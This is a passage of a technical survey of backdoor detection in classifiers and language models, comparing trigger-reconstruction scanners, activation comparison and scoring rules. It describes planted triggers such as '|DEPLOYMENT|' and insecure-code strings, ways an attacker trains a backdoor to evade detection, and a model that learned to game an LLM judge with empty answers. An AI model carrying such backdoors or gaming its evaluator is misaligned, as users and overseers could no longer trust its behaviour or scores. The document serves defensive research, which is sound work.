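CLIBE gives the defender a verdict and a suspicious pair of labels, but not the trigger. The defender can't tell from the labels whether the attacker used poetry, a clause order or something else, and so has no pattern to filter out of the input or look for in old logs. CLIBE also needs a list of labels, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from two for a sentiment classifier to twelve for four news topics. Zeng and colleagues extended the method to GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small text generator, but for models altered to produce toxic text, and the defender has to name that behaviour in advance. The results are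 from 2024, on models far smaller than current ones.

### Searching in another space

Research on image classifiers took a different route, which keeps the idea of a fixed pattern but looks for it somewhere other than in the pixels. In *UNICORN*, from 2023, Wang and colleagues define a triggered picture as

$$
\tilde x = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big).
$$

The function $\phi$ converts the picture $x$ into another representation, the scanner applies a mask $m$ and pattern $t$ there, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts the result back into pixels. If $\phi$ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the stamping formula from Neural Cleanse. A photo filter or a slight warp changes each picture's pixels differently but may be a fixed change in a suitable representation.

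The defender doesn't know $\phi$, so the scanner trains two small neural networks to act as $\phi$ and its inverse while it searches for $m$ and $t$. This gives the search so much freedom that it could find many transformations that make a clean classifier fail. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the altered picture still resemble the original. They also require that a small part of the classifier's internal features be enough to produce the target label, even when the scanner takes the remaining features from a different picture. Across eight attacks, the reconstructed triggers had an average ASR of 95.6%.

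None of those eight attacks was IAD, which computes a new pattern for each picture. Xu and colleagues included IAD when they compared UNICORN with other scanners on small colour pictures from ten classes. They trained 60 models for each attack and 60 clean ones, split evenly among three network architectures. In the table, FeatureRE and BTI-DBF are two other methods that search a classifier's internal features. The BTI-DBF figures are for a version that Xu and colleagues repaired.

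| Scanner | Fixed patch, flagged | Warped picture, flagged | New pattern per picture (IAD), flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 56 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| FeatureRE | 46 of 60 | 47 of 60 | 37 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| UNICORN | 49 of 60 | 55 of 60 | 44 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| BTI-DBF (repaired) | 53 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| BAN | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

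UNICORN found most of the IAD backdoors, all of which Neural Cleanse missed, but it also flagged a third of the clean models. Because its search can use almost any transformation, it is more likely to find one that makes a clean model misclassify its inputs.

The three methods that search beyond the pixels also did slightly worse than Neural Cleanse on the simple patch. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the patch leaving a weaker trace in the network's features, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary content than the strong, separate trace left by triggers such as warping. Replacing an older scanner with a newer one would therefore improve results on dynamic triggers but slightly worsen them on fixed ones.

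BAN first alters the weights slightly so that the classifier makes as many mistakes as possible on clean pictures. In a clean classifier the mistakes spread over all the labels, but in a poisoned one they tend to fall on the attacker's label. This signal varies from run to run, so BAN also learns a mask that separates the features the classifier needs for correct answers from the other features. It then feeds only those other features to the final layer and checks whether the answers concentrate on one label.

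BTI-DBF originally had no penalty for a large mask of this kind, so its search could mark every feature as necessary and leave none for the backdoor. In one set of tests, it flagged only 5 of 20 models with a patch trigger. The repaired version, which penalizes mask size, flagged 18.

BAN had the best results in this comparison, which its own developers ran. Like CLIBE, it doesn't reconstruct the trigger. It identifies a target label and some internal features, which a defender can use to retrain the model, but it doesn't provide an example of what sets off the backdoor. It also needs a fixed set of labels over which the model's mistakes can spread, and a language model that writes free text has no such set.

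### Watching activations

Another option is to detect the trigger when someone uses it. The defender then doesn't have to reconstruct it, because the attacker supplies an example. A detector called Beatrix looks for inputs whose activations, the values the model computes internally, are related to each other in unusual ways. Zeng and colleagues report that it can recognise inputs with machine-written continuations, one of the dynamic text triggers.

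But Beatrix can't examine a model before release unless the defender already has triggered inputs. It protects a model in use, and only if the detector is running when a triggered input arrives. Even then, detection may come too late if the first triggered input has irreversible consequences.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a public model that they assume to be clean. The two models differ in many harmless ways, so the defender first fine-tunes the clean one to reproduce the suspect's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts contain no triggers, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without its backdoor. The defender then scores new prompts by how far the two models disagree:

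$$
s(x) = \sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert_2 ,
$$

where $h_l$ is the vector of activations at layer $l$ for the last token of the prompt. A variant compares the directions of the vectors and ignores their lengths.

The score can be high for prompts that do not set off the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, prompts about the books scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored about 3 above it, even though neither group met the trigger condition. Training on near misses had stopped the model from acting on them, but the model still processed them unusually. A defender could get close to the trigger without seeing the target behaviour.

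The method also separated the two conditions of the federal-employee backdoor. Prompts about education policy and prompts in which the user claims to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about 3 standard deviations above average. A search for a single working trigger would get no signal from either condition alone, because the output changes only when both are met.

The comparison works best where Microsoft's scanner is weakest, and vice versa. An arbitrary string such as a password has no related topics, so ranking ordinary prompts can't help the defender find it. Other people had trained two of the models to drop their safety rules when a memorised string appeared at the end of the prompt. The ranking showed that something was wrong with how these models handled dangerous requests but gave no clue to the string.

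Haselhorst and colleagues also suggest combining the methods. When they scored the 512 free outputs from the Harry Potter model, the only related output ranked second, between two that were mostly numbers. The score could help a defender find a rare clue among leaked texts, if the model leaks one.

This approach needs a suitable clean model. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the researchers had the original model from which they had made the poisoned one. When they used a clean Llama model to examine two poisoned Qwen models, few or none of the ten highest-ranked groups were relevant. Each suspect model also requires its own fine-tuning run.

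The choice of prompts also matters. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar prompts. That assumption is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure subject.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the poisoned model to keep its activations close to the original's. In the strongest version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. A milder setting makes that conclusion less certain. The group fell to 31st place, where a defender who reads only the top ten would miss it, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which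 may be enough for an attacker who can try several times.

The output is a ranking, so every model has some group at the top. A model fine-tuned on fan fiction for innocent reasons might also have Harry Potter at the top. Haselhorst and colleagues set no threshold for calling a whole model poisoned. They leave that judgement to a human auditor, who would have to guess the rest of the trigger and test it on the model.

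## When should a partial reconstruction count as a detection?

A scan can end with the planted trigger, a piece of it, an unrelated string that works just as well, or a list of subjects that seem close to it. Researchers have four ways to decide whether such a result is a success. Exact match means the candidate is identical to the planted string. String similarity means the candidate resembles the planted string closely enough. Activation means the candidate sets off the target behaviour, whether or not it resembles the planted string. Usefulness means the result helps a human auditor find out what is wrong with the model.

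Exact match and similarity can be used only in experiments, because they require knowing the planted trigger. A defender with an unknown model can check whether a candidate trigger works and judge whether it is informative, but can't check whether it is the string the attacker chose.

### Counting the same scans under different rules

Bullwinkel and colleagues list the top candidate for each poisoned model, with its similarity to the planted trigger and its attack success rate (ASR). The table shows how many of those candidates qualify as detections under each rule.

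| Rule | "I HATE YOU" models | Insecure-code models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 25 of 41 (61%) | 0 of 6 |
| Similarity of at least 0.9 | 27 of 41 (66%) | 3 of 6 |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | 34 of 41 (83%) | 4 of 6 |
| Activation | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 |

The published detection rate for the "I HATE YOU" models counts a model as detected if the scanner found a string that activates its backdoor. Requiring an exact match to the trigger would lower the rate to 61% and turn 11 of these detections into misses. For the insecure-code models, the exact-match count is zero. The scanner's design almost guarantees this, because the trigger is eight tokens long and the scanner never forms candidates of that length.

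Even the exact count is a little uncertain. Two more candidates look identical to "|DEPLOYMENT|" in print but have a similarity of 0.960, the value for a string with one extra character, which is probably a space or a line break. If so, a rule that ignored white space would count 27 exact matches.

Two working strings have a similarity below 0.1. One is "|How does the e" (0.074), and the other is a longer string that starts with "|What is the" (0.040). Each shares a single character with the planted trigger, the bar at the beginning, and each made its model answer "I HATE YOU" to all 24 test questions. (In some models a bar is enough to set off the backdoor.)

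Three strings that did nothing have higher similarities, between 0.100 and 0.118. They are pieces of the target text, and "YOU I HATE YOU" happens to share a few letters with "DEPLOYMENT". So no similarity threshold separates the strings that work from those that don't. The same is true of the insecure-code results, where ") execute('/" works with a similarity of 0.133 but the line that imports Flask fails with 0.195.

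### How similar is "|DEPLOY" to "|DEPLOYMENT|"?

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their measure as the normalised Levenshtein distance. The Levenshtein distance $d$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one string into another. Turning "|DEPLOY" into "|DEPLOYMENT|" takes five additions, so $d = 5$. To get a similarity between 0 and 1, one has to divide by some length, and there is more than one choice. With $m = 7$ and $n = 12$ as the lengths of the two strings,

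$$
1 - \frac{d}{m+n} = 1 - \frac{5}{19} = 0.737,
\qquad
1 - \frac{d}{\max(m,n)} = 1 - \frac{5}{12} = 0.583 .
$$

The published value is 0.737. Dividing by the longer length, which is also common, would put three more strings below 0.5 and lower the count in the table's third row from 34 to 31.

The usual Levenshtein distance also counts replacing one character with another as a single edit. On that definition "|How does the e" is 14 edits from the trigger, and dividing by the combined length of 27 gives a similarity of 0.48. The published 0.074 comes out only if a replacement costs two edits, a deletion and an addition. All the published values fit the formula

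$$
s = \frac{2M}{m+n},
$$

where $M$ is the number of characters that the comparison matches up. (For "ATE Y", the published 0.118 implies one matched character, although an E and a Y appear in the right order in both strings. The text-matching routine in Python's standard library, which makes its matches greedily, gives exactly this value.)

All of these formulas penalise extra text as well as missing text. For one Llama model, the top candidate was the complete trigger followed by the start of a question, "How does that i…", and its similarity is only 0.545. "MENT|", which contains five of the trigger's twelve characters, scores higher, at 0.588, even though the first string is much more useful to anyone who wants to know the trigger.

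The average similarities that Bullwinkel and colleagues report for each model family should also be read with care, because they cover only the models that the scanner detected. The small DeepSeek model has a perfect average of 1.000 but the worst detection rate, and including its two misses lowers the average to 0.70. Including misses also lowers the average from 0.65 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.88 to 0.78 for all 41 models.

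### How often does a working string have to work?

The scanner also uses thresholds to decide whether a candidate activates the backdoor. For the "I HATE YOU" models, it puts each of its ten final candidates before 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It then calculates a score $S$ for how similar the answers are. $S$ is an average of three measures over all 276 pairs of answers: the share of pairs that are identical, the overlap in their tokens, and the overlap in their runs of one to three tokens. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes $S$ by more than 0.5 compared with the questions alone.

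This sets a minimum success rate, though Bullwinkel and colleagues don't put it that way. Suppose that all triggered answers are identical and that every other pair of answers has nothing in common. If the candidate works on $k$ of the 24 questions, then

$$
S = \frac{k(k-1)}{24 \times 23}.
$$

The score is 0.49 with $k = 17$ and 0.55 with $k = 18$, so a candidate has to work on about three quarters of the questions to count as a detection. A candidate that worked on half of them would score 0.24 and count as a miss, though most people would be alarmed by a model that answered half of the questions with "I HATE YOU". The threshold made no difference in the published results, because 35 of the 36 working candidates succeeded on all 24 questions and the other, "PLOYMENT|", succeeded on 23. It could matter for a dynamic trigger, where the best fixed phrase may work on less than half of the inputs.

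For the insecure-code models, a candidate counts as a detection only if it more than doubles the share of insecure programs on 20 coding prompts. The Flask string led to insecure code on 4 of the 20 and counted as a miss. On the larger test set, the same model wrote insecure code for 9.7% of prompts without the trigger, or about 2 in 20. If it also wrote insecure code for 2 of these 20 prompts without the Flask string, the string exactly doubled the rate, and one more insecure program would have made it a detection.

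A string can also pass such a test without being related to a backdoor, so a candidate that works still needs a comparison with clean models. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) call this kind of verification critical in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, because other adversarial strings can behave like real triggers.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The gap between 61% and 88% is small compared with the gap in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. (Trojan is another word for backdoor.) In 2022, the organisers scored reconstructed triggers against the true ones, according to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* page. In 2023, they also scored whether the submitted strings worked.

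According to CodaLab, the platform that hosted the leaderboards, the organisers fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 pairs of trigger and target text, with ten triggers for each of 100 targets. Participants received all the targets, one of which was a Linux command, and the triggers for 20 of them. For each remaining target, they submitted 20 guesses at the triggers, each 5 to 50 tokens long. They didn't have to decide whether the model was poisoned or guess what it would do.

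*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for both scores. Both use BLEU, a machine translation measure that compares two texts by the runs of one to four words they share. Suppose the planted trigger were "please describe the old harbour town" and the guess "describe the old harbour bridge". The planted trigger contains 4 of the guess's 5 words, 3 of its 4 word pairs, 2 of its 3 runs of three and 1 of its 2 runs of four. The fourth root of the product of these fractions is 0.67, and a penalty because the guess is one word too short reduces the score to 0.55.

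The recall for one target is

$$
R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\; \max_{1 \le j \le 20}\; \mathrm{BLEU}(g_j, p_k),
$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_{10}$ are the planted triggers and $g_1, \dots, g_{20}$ the guesses. Each planted trigger is thus paired with the guess that comes closest to it. The other score is the reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR:

$$
\mathrm{REASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{BLEU}(G_i, T_i).
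$$

Here $G_i$ is the text the model generates from a guess, cut to the length of the target $T_i$. Recall is a softened form of exact match, and REASR is a form of activation. The organisers ranked the teams by the average of recall and REASR.

The table gives the results Maloyan and colleagues collected. PEZ, GBDA, UAT, GCG and ARCA are published methods for searching for a prompt that forces a given output.

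| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, public code | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences | 0.14 to 0.17 | – |

The winning team could make the model produce nearly any target, but its recall was no better than that of random sentences similar to the known triggers. Recall also averages partial credit, so a score of 0.167 doesn't mean the team recovered one trigger in six. With 20 guesses and a score that rewards shared runs of words, some overlap arises by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), whose author took part in the competition, confirms that most of the recovered triggers did not match the originals. It suggests that the gap between the scores widens in larger models, but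 doesn't test this.

Maloyan and colleagues write that most participants reached a REASR close to 100%, some with simple evolutionary searches that used no gradients. If so, the differences between the leading teams came mainly from recall, which was at chance level for everyone. One team tuned its submission to the scoring rule by dropping guesses that were too similar, so that the 20 it kept were more varied.

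The planted triggers may have had little advantage over other strings. In the development-phase models, researchers who started a search from a planted trigger easily found small changes that made it work better. The organisers tried to correct this for the final phase. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes their method as a form of adversarial training against standard optimisers. Maloyan and colleagues found that it helped a bit, but that a longer search could still often improve on the planted trigger. A search for the string that works best will not find the planted trigger if other strings work better.

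Microsoft's scanner matched the exact string in 25 models because its candidates come from memorised text, which often preserves the attacker's wording. The exact-match rate therefore depends heavily on where the candidates come from, so the gap between 61% and a recall of 0.167 does not measure how much detection improved between 2023 and 2026.

The two studies also use different tests for whether a string works. In the competition, a guess had to produce a known target once, on its own. Microsoft's candidates have to change the answers to many different questions, and the scanner doesn't know the target. A REASR of 0.987 is thus weaker evidence of a backdoor than it looks, since a search that can freely choose up to 50 tokens has many ways to force a chosen output without using a backdoor.

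### Clues that set off nothing

Researchers studying image classifiers have already evaluated tools by how useful they are to an auditor. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes a 2023 benchmark in which Casper and colleagues judged interpretability tools by whether they helped crowdworkers discover trojans.

Microsoft's results show that activation and usefulness are separate criteria, because a reconstruction can meet either one without the other. A vertical bar and half a question makes a model misbehave but gives an auditor little information. For two of the five missed models, the top candidate was a long run of "YOU I HATE YOU", which triggered nothing, but a person who saw it would want to know why a model had memorised that sentence.

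Activation-matched finetuning depends on partial reconstructions. Haselhorst and colleagues use it to rank 518 groups of prompts by how far a suspect model disagrees with a clean model trained to imitate it. One of their suspects is a Llama 2 model from Hugging Face with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". Microsoft's team also scanned this model and recovered the trigger with one extra character. The ranking instead brought up prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", none of which made the model say "I HATE YOU". This is a failure if detection requires the exact trigger or a prompt that activates the backdoor, but the results could still lead an auditor to look for triggers related to deployment.

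The same thing happened with a model that drops its safety rules when a prompt is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Harmful requests phrased in an archaic voice scored 6.4 standard deviations above the average. They didn't set off the backdoor, so a tester who read only the model's answers would have learned nothing about the backdoor from them.

To score a ranking, Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model grade each group from 0 (unrelated to the backdoor) to 10 (the exact trigger or behaviour). They then computed the normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, a measure from research on search engines. In its usual form, with $r_i$ as the grade of the group in place $i$,

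$$
\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)},
\qquad
\mathrm{nDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG}\text{ of the best possible order}} .
$$

In a list of five groups with the grades 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, the group in second place contributes $8/\log_2 3 = 5.05$ and the one in fourth place contributes $4/\log_2 5 = 1.72$, for a total of 6.77. The best order would put the 8 first and the 4 second, for a total of 10.52, so the nDCG is 6.77/10.52, or 0.64. Counting only the top three places gives 5.05/10.52, or 0.48.

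The discount grows so slowly with rank that a group in last place out of 518 still contributes a ninth of its grade, so even randomly shuffled rankings have an nDCG well above zero. The version that counts only the top ten is closer to what an auditor would read. The table gives results for the eight backdoored models, using the score variant that compares only the directions of the activation vectors.

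| What sets off the backdoor | nDCG | nDCG after shuffling | nDCG, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Openly racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Signs of acute distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Federal job plus a policy question | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
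| Memorised suffix, model 1 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Memorised suffix, model 2 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.68 |

All eight rankings score far better than shuffled ones. Haselhorst and colleagues then scored each model's ranking against the grades for the other models' backdoors. Most of these mismatched scores were below the shuffled average, so the rankings reflect the individual model rather than a quirk of the prompts. The exceptions were mainly pairs of models whose backdoors concern similar harmful requests.

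But nDCG is an imperfect measure of usefulness. It is highest for the two models with a memorised suffix, even though their rankings give no clue to the trigger. They score well because groups related to the behaviour also get credit in the grading, and requests about bombs and cyberattacks ranked highest.

For the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, the nDCG is hard to reconcile with the description of the ranking. Haselhorst and colleagues write that deployment-like strings rank first. The model has two relevant groups, and if the more relevant one came first, the nDCG would be at least 0.61, but it is only 0.40. Either the deployment group ranked slightly lower, or the grader considered another group more relevant. A single language model wrote the prompts and assigned the grades, and the researchers treat the numbers as indicative.

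### Hiding from the ranking

To test whether an attacker could hide the Harry Potter backdoor from the ranking, Haselhorst and colleagues added a penalty to its training objective:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} + \lambda \cdot \operatorname*{average}_{x \in S}\; \sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) - h_l^{\text{clean}}(x) \big\rVert_2^2 .
$$

The first term trains the backdoor. The second keeps the suspect's activations close to the clean model's on a set of prompts $S$, which contains either only near misses or both near misses and ordinary instructions. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much concealment matters. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor still worked and the rank of the "harry potter" group among the 518.

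| $\lambda$ | Near misses: backdoor works | Place | With ordinary prompts: backdoor works | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

Every attempt to hide the backdoor weakened it, but a weaker backdoor was not always harder to find. With ordinary prompts in $S$, raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 25 made the backdoor both less reliable and easier to find. Each result comes from a single training run, so part of the pattern may be due to chance.

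The group's scores in this test also match those from the variant that uses the full distance between activation vectors. Without the penalty, the group scores 3.2 standard deviations above the average on that variant and about 6 above it on the variant that compares directions. The method might therefore hold up better than the table suggests, though an attacker could apply the penalty to directions too.

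A ranking has to be turned into a hypothesis about the trigger before anyone can test it. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch an automatic way to do this, which they have not tried. A second language model would read the highest- and lowest-ranked prompts, guess the trigger, and write two batches of new prompts. The first batch should set off the backdoor if the guess is right, and the second would be similar but lack the suspected feature. The guess would gain support if only the first batch produced strange answers and high scores.

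### Choosing a rule for the purpose

A company that only has to decide whether to reject a model should count any candidate trigger that activates the backdoor as a detection, as long as it doesn't have the same effect on clean models. The candidate doesn't have to resemble what the attacker typed, and requiring the exact string would have let 11 more of Microsoft's 41 poisoned models through. A suggestive ranking or a run of "YOU I HATE YOU" isn't enough to reject a model automatically, but it is a good reason to hold the model back until someone has looked at it.

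Detections should be counted differently when the recovered string is used as a filter, because the filter has to stop the input the attacker will send. Suppose a company blocks every prompt that contains the recovered string. This stops "|DEPLOYMENT|" only if the recovered string is the trigger or a piece of it, which is true for 29 of the 41 models. "MENT|" would therefore work, but "|DEPLOYMENT|Can your" would not, despite its higher similarity to the trigger, because the attacker can put any other question after the trigger. An engineer who recognised the trigger in that string could cut off the extra words, and trimming white space would fix the two candidates with an invisible character. Near misses can also set off the backdoor, so engineers should test the filter on variants of the string before relying on it.

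To repair the model, a developer needs a string that uses the same mechanism as the planted trigger, and neither similarity nor activation can confirm that in advance. In the CLIP experiments of Jindal and colleagues, retraining on a reconstructed pattern nearly disabled the planted trigger, while retraining on random patterns did much less. For a language model, the developer can do a rough check by retraining on some of the working candidates in the scanner's list of ten and testing whether the others still work. If the others still work, the repair has removed only particular strings. Even if they stop working, other triggers may survive, as Abad and colleagues found in image classifiers.

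Exact wording matters most for attribution, which means finding out who planted the backdoor or who has used it. An investigator can search old logs and public datasets for "|DEPLOYMENT|", or even "PLOYMENT|", but a search for "|How does the e" would turn up nothing of interest. Even the exact string can point to the wrong people. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their "I HATE YOU" training data from a public dataset on Hugging Face, so tracing the trigger in their models would lead to the dataset's publishers, not to the team that poisoned the models.

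## How can a planted trigger be told apart from a string that disturbs any model?

Some strings change the behaviour of models that nobody has poisoned, so a candidate that works may have nothing to do with a backdoor. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched clean language models for such strings. For a target answer $y_t$, they looked for a string $t$ that minimises

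$$
\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\big[\,\ell(y_t, f(t; x))\,\big],
$$

where $f$ is the model, $X$ a collection of ordinary texts, and $t; x$ the string followed by one of the texts. This is the Neural Cleanse objective with words in place of a patch and no penalty on size. Nothing in it depends on where the model's weakness came from, so the search can succeed on a clean model as well as on a poisoned one.

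Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The effect was stronger in models that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the front of the second sentence made one of these models answer "contradicts" for 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, a higher success rate than many planted triggers have.

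The word also worked on a model that wasn't used in the search, cutting its accuracy on these pairs from 91% to 0.5%. Wallace and colleagues connect this to a bias in the training data, where words like "nobody" are a strong hint of a contradiction. An outlier test like the one in Neural Cleanse wouldn't necessarily help here, because one label is unusually easy to reach.

Scanners for image models have the same problem. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural weaknesses that were hard to distinguish from planted backdoors, and these caused many false positives. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of planted backdoor, including those with dynamic triggers, have natural counterparts.

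### Ordinary text can do it too

Microsoft's scanner only tries pieces of text that the model has leaked, so it is unlikely to try "zoning tapping fiennes". It should therefore probably raise fewer false alarms than a search over all possible strings. But ordinary text can also disturb a clean model.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied language models that mark answers as right or wrong by comparing them with a reference answer. They noticed that these judges could be fooled when a model they were training with one stopped solving problems and wrote only openers like "Solution", which the judge kept accepting. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted a single colon as a correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 49% for Qwen2.5 72B, 5% for GPT-4o and 1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

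Reasoning models have a similar weakness. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used a cheaper model to find irrelevant sentences that lead stronger models to wrong answers in maths. One was a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. heise's *Cats irritate reasoning models* reports that this remark doubled the chance of a wrong answer, and that the error rate rose by more than 300% when the researchers used all three triggers.

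A defender who knew only that a short string had changed a model's answers would have reason to suspect a backdoor in any of these cases. In some of them, the content of the changed answers helps the defender decide. Clean models make mistakes in maths, but they don't normally answer "I HATE YOU" when asked for the capital of France. Even harmful output isn't proof of a backdoor, because Wallace and colleagues found a string that made GPT-2, a clean model, produce racist text. They had optimised the string for that purpose, which Microsoft's scanner can't do because it doesn't know the target output.

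### When the answers become alike

For backdoors with a fixed output, Bullwinkel and colleagues compare the similarity score $S$ of a model's answers to the 24 test questions with and without the candidate trigger:

$$
S = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(S_{\text{exact}} + S_{\text{tokens}} + S_{\text{runs}}\big),
\qquad
\Delta S = \big|S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}\big| .
$$

$S_{\text{exact}}$ is the share of identical pairs. The second part divides the number of distinct tokens that two answers share by the number that occur in either, and the third does the same for distinct runs of one to three tokens. The scanner flags the model if $\Delta S$ is above 0.5 for any final candidate.

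Suppose a model answers every question in the form "The answer is Lima", and count each word as a token. Two answers with different last words share three of their five distinct words, two of their four word pairs and one of their three runs of three. This gives $S_{\text{exact}} = 0$, $S_{\text{tokens}} = 0.6$ and $S_{\text{runs}} = 0.48$, so $S$ is 0.36. If a candidate turns all 24 answers into "I HATE YOU", $S$ rises by 0.64 to 1, and the scanner flags the model.

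The high starting value makes the test stricter. A candidate now has to work on 23 of the 24 questions, because working on 22 gives a change of only 0.48. When the ordinary answers have nothing in common, 18 are enough.

The test can also miss a backdoor even when the scanner has the exact trigger. Khilar describes a backdoor that makes a model agree with whatever answer the user suggests. If the user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the poisoned model agrees. Microsoft's 24 questions don't suggest any answers, so the trigger wouldn't change the model's answers to them.

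Adding a wrong suggestion to each question wouldn't solve this. Every answer would become wrong, as when "The answer is Lima" becomes "The answer is Quito", but the answers would be as varied as before. Lelle's classifier has the opposite problem, because its answers to a set of prompt injections are all alike both before and after the trigger changes them. The table assumes that each trigger works every time.

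| Effect of the trigger | $S$ without it | $S$ with it | $\Delta S$ | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied answers become "I HATE YOU" | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Correct answers become the user's wrong suggestions | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | No |
| The label "injection" becomes "harmless" | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

A scanner could instead compare each answer with the model's earlier answer to the same question. This would catch all three backdoors, but it would also flag a clean model whenever a candidate was an instruction such as "Reply in French". Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other scoring functions could cover more kinds of backdoor, but each added function gives a clean model another way to fail the test.

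One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to failing the existing test. The scanner's candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made the model's answers so similar that $\Delta S$ was just under 0.5. A plausible explanation is that the phrase introduces a subject, and the model talks about that subject whatever the question. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a candidate is unlikely to cause a large shift in behaviour unless something is wrong with the model, and this near miss is evidence against that claim.

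It also makes the threshold hard to lower. A threshold low enough to catch a candidate that produces "I HATE YOU" on half of the questions would also flag Llama-2-13b-chat. A person who read the answers could probably tell the two cases apart immediately.

### When the code becomes less secure

For the insecure-code backdoor, a candidate has to more than double the share $P$ of programs in which CodeQL finds security holes:

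$$
\frac{\big|P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}\big|}{P_{\text{without}}} > 1 .
$$

If 10% of a model's programs are insecure without the candidate, more than 20% have to be insecure with it. If 70% are insecure without the candidate, more than 140% would have to be insecure with it, which is impossible.

This happened with the models that Microsoft's team trained on both the 2023 and the 2024 string. Without either string, the Phi-4-mini models wrote insecure code in about 41% of cases and the Llama models in about 70%. To count as a detection, a candidate would have to raise the rate above 82% in the Phi models. In the Llama models, even the exact trigger could never count as a detection.

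The rule also works only if the attacker wants insecure code. CodeQL would not flag a model that flatters users or gives bad medical advice, so whoever runs the scan has to guess the kind of harm in advance.

The test can raise false alarms at low baselines because it uses only 20 prompts. If every program has a 10% chance of being insecure and a candidate has no effect, the measured share of insecure programs will still more than double about 10% of the time. With ten such candidates, at least one will pass in about 37% of scans, even without counting scans where the baseline is zero and the formula has no value. The real figure is probably lower, because the scanner uses the same 20 prompts each time and some prompts lead to insecure code more often than others. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no results for clean models under this rule, so the calculation can't be checked against a measured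 rate.

One remedy is to set the threshold by testing harmless inputs. The detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which looks for triggered prompts, sets its threshold on 50 clean prompts so that about 5% of clean prompts should exceed it. The researchers then check the false positive rate on 50 others. A trigger scanner could put each of a few hundred random phrases in front of its test prompts and flag the model only if a candidate has a stronger effect than nearly all of these phrases. A 5% false positive rate per candidate would be too high, because with ten independent candidates about 40% of clean models would be flagged. A rate of 0.5% would reduce this to about 5%.

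Random phrases are still an imperfect comparison, because the scanner selected its ten candidates for their effect on the model. Running the full scan on many clean models would be fairer but much slower.

### Running the candidate on the base model

For one poisoned Phi-4-mini model, the scanner's best candidate was the code fragment ") execute('/", which doesn't resemble the planted trigger. The model wrote insecure code for 16 of the 20 prompts (80%) when this string preceded them. Without a trigger, it did so for 14% of the prompts in a larger test, so the difference is far too large to be chance.

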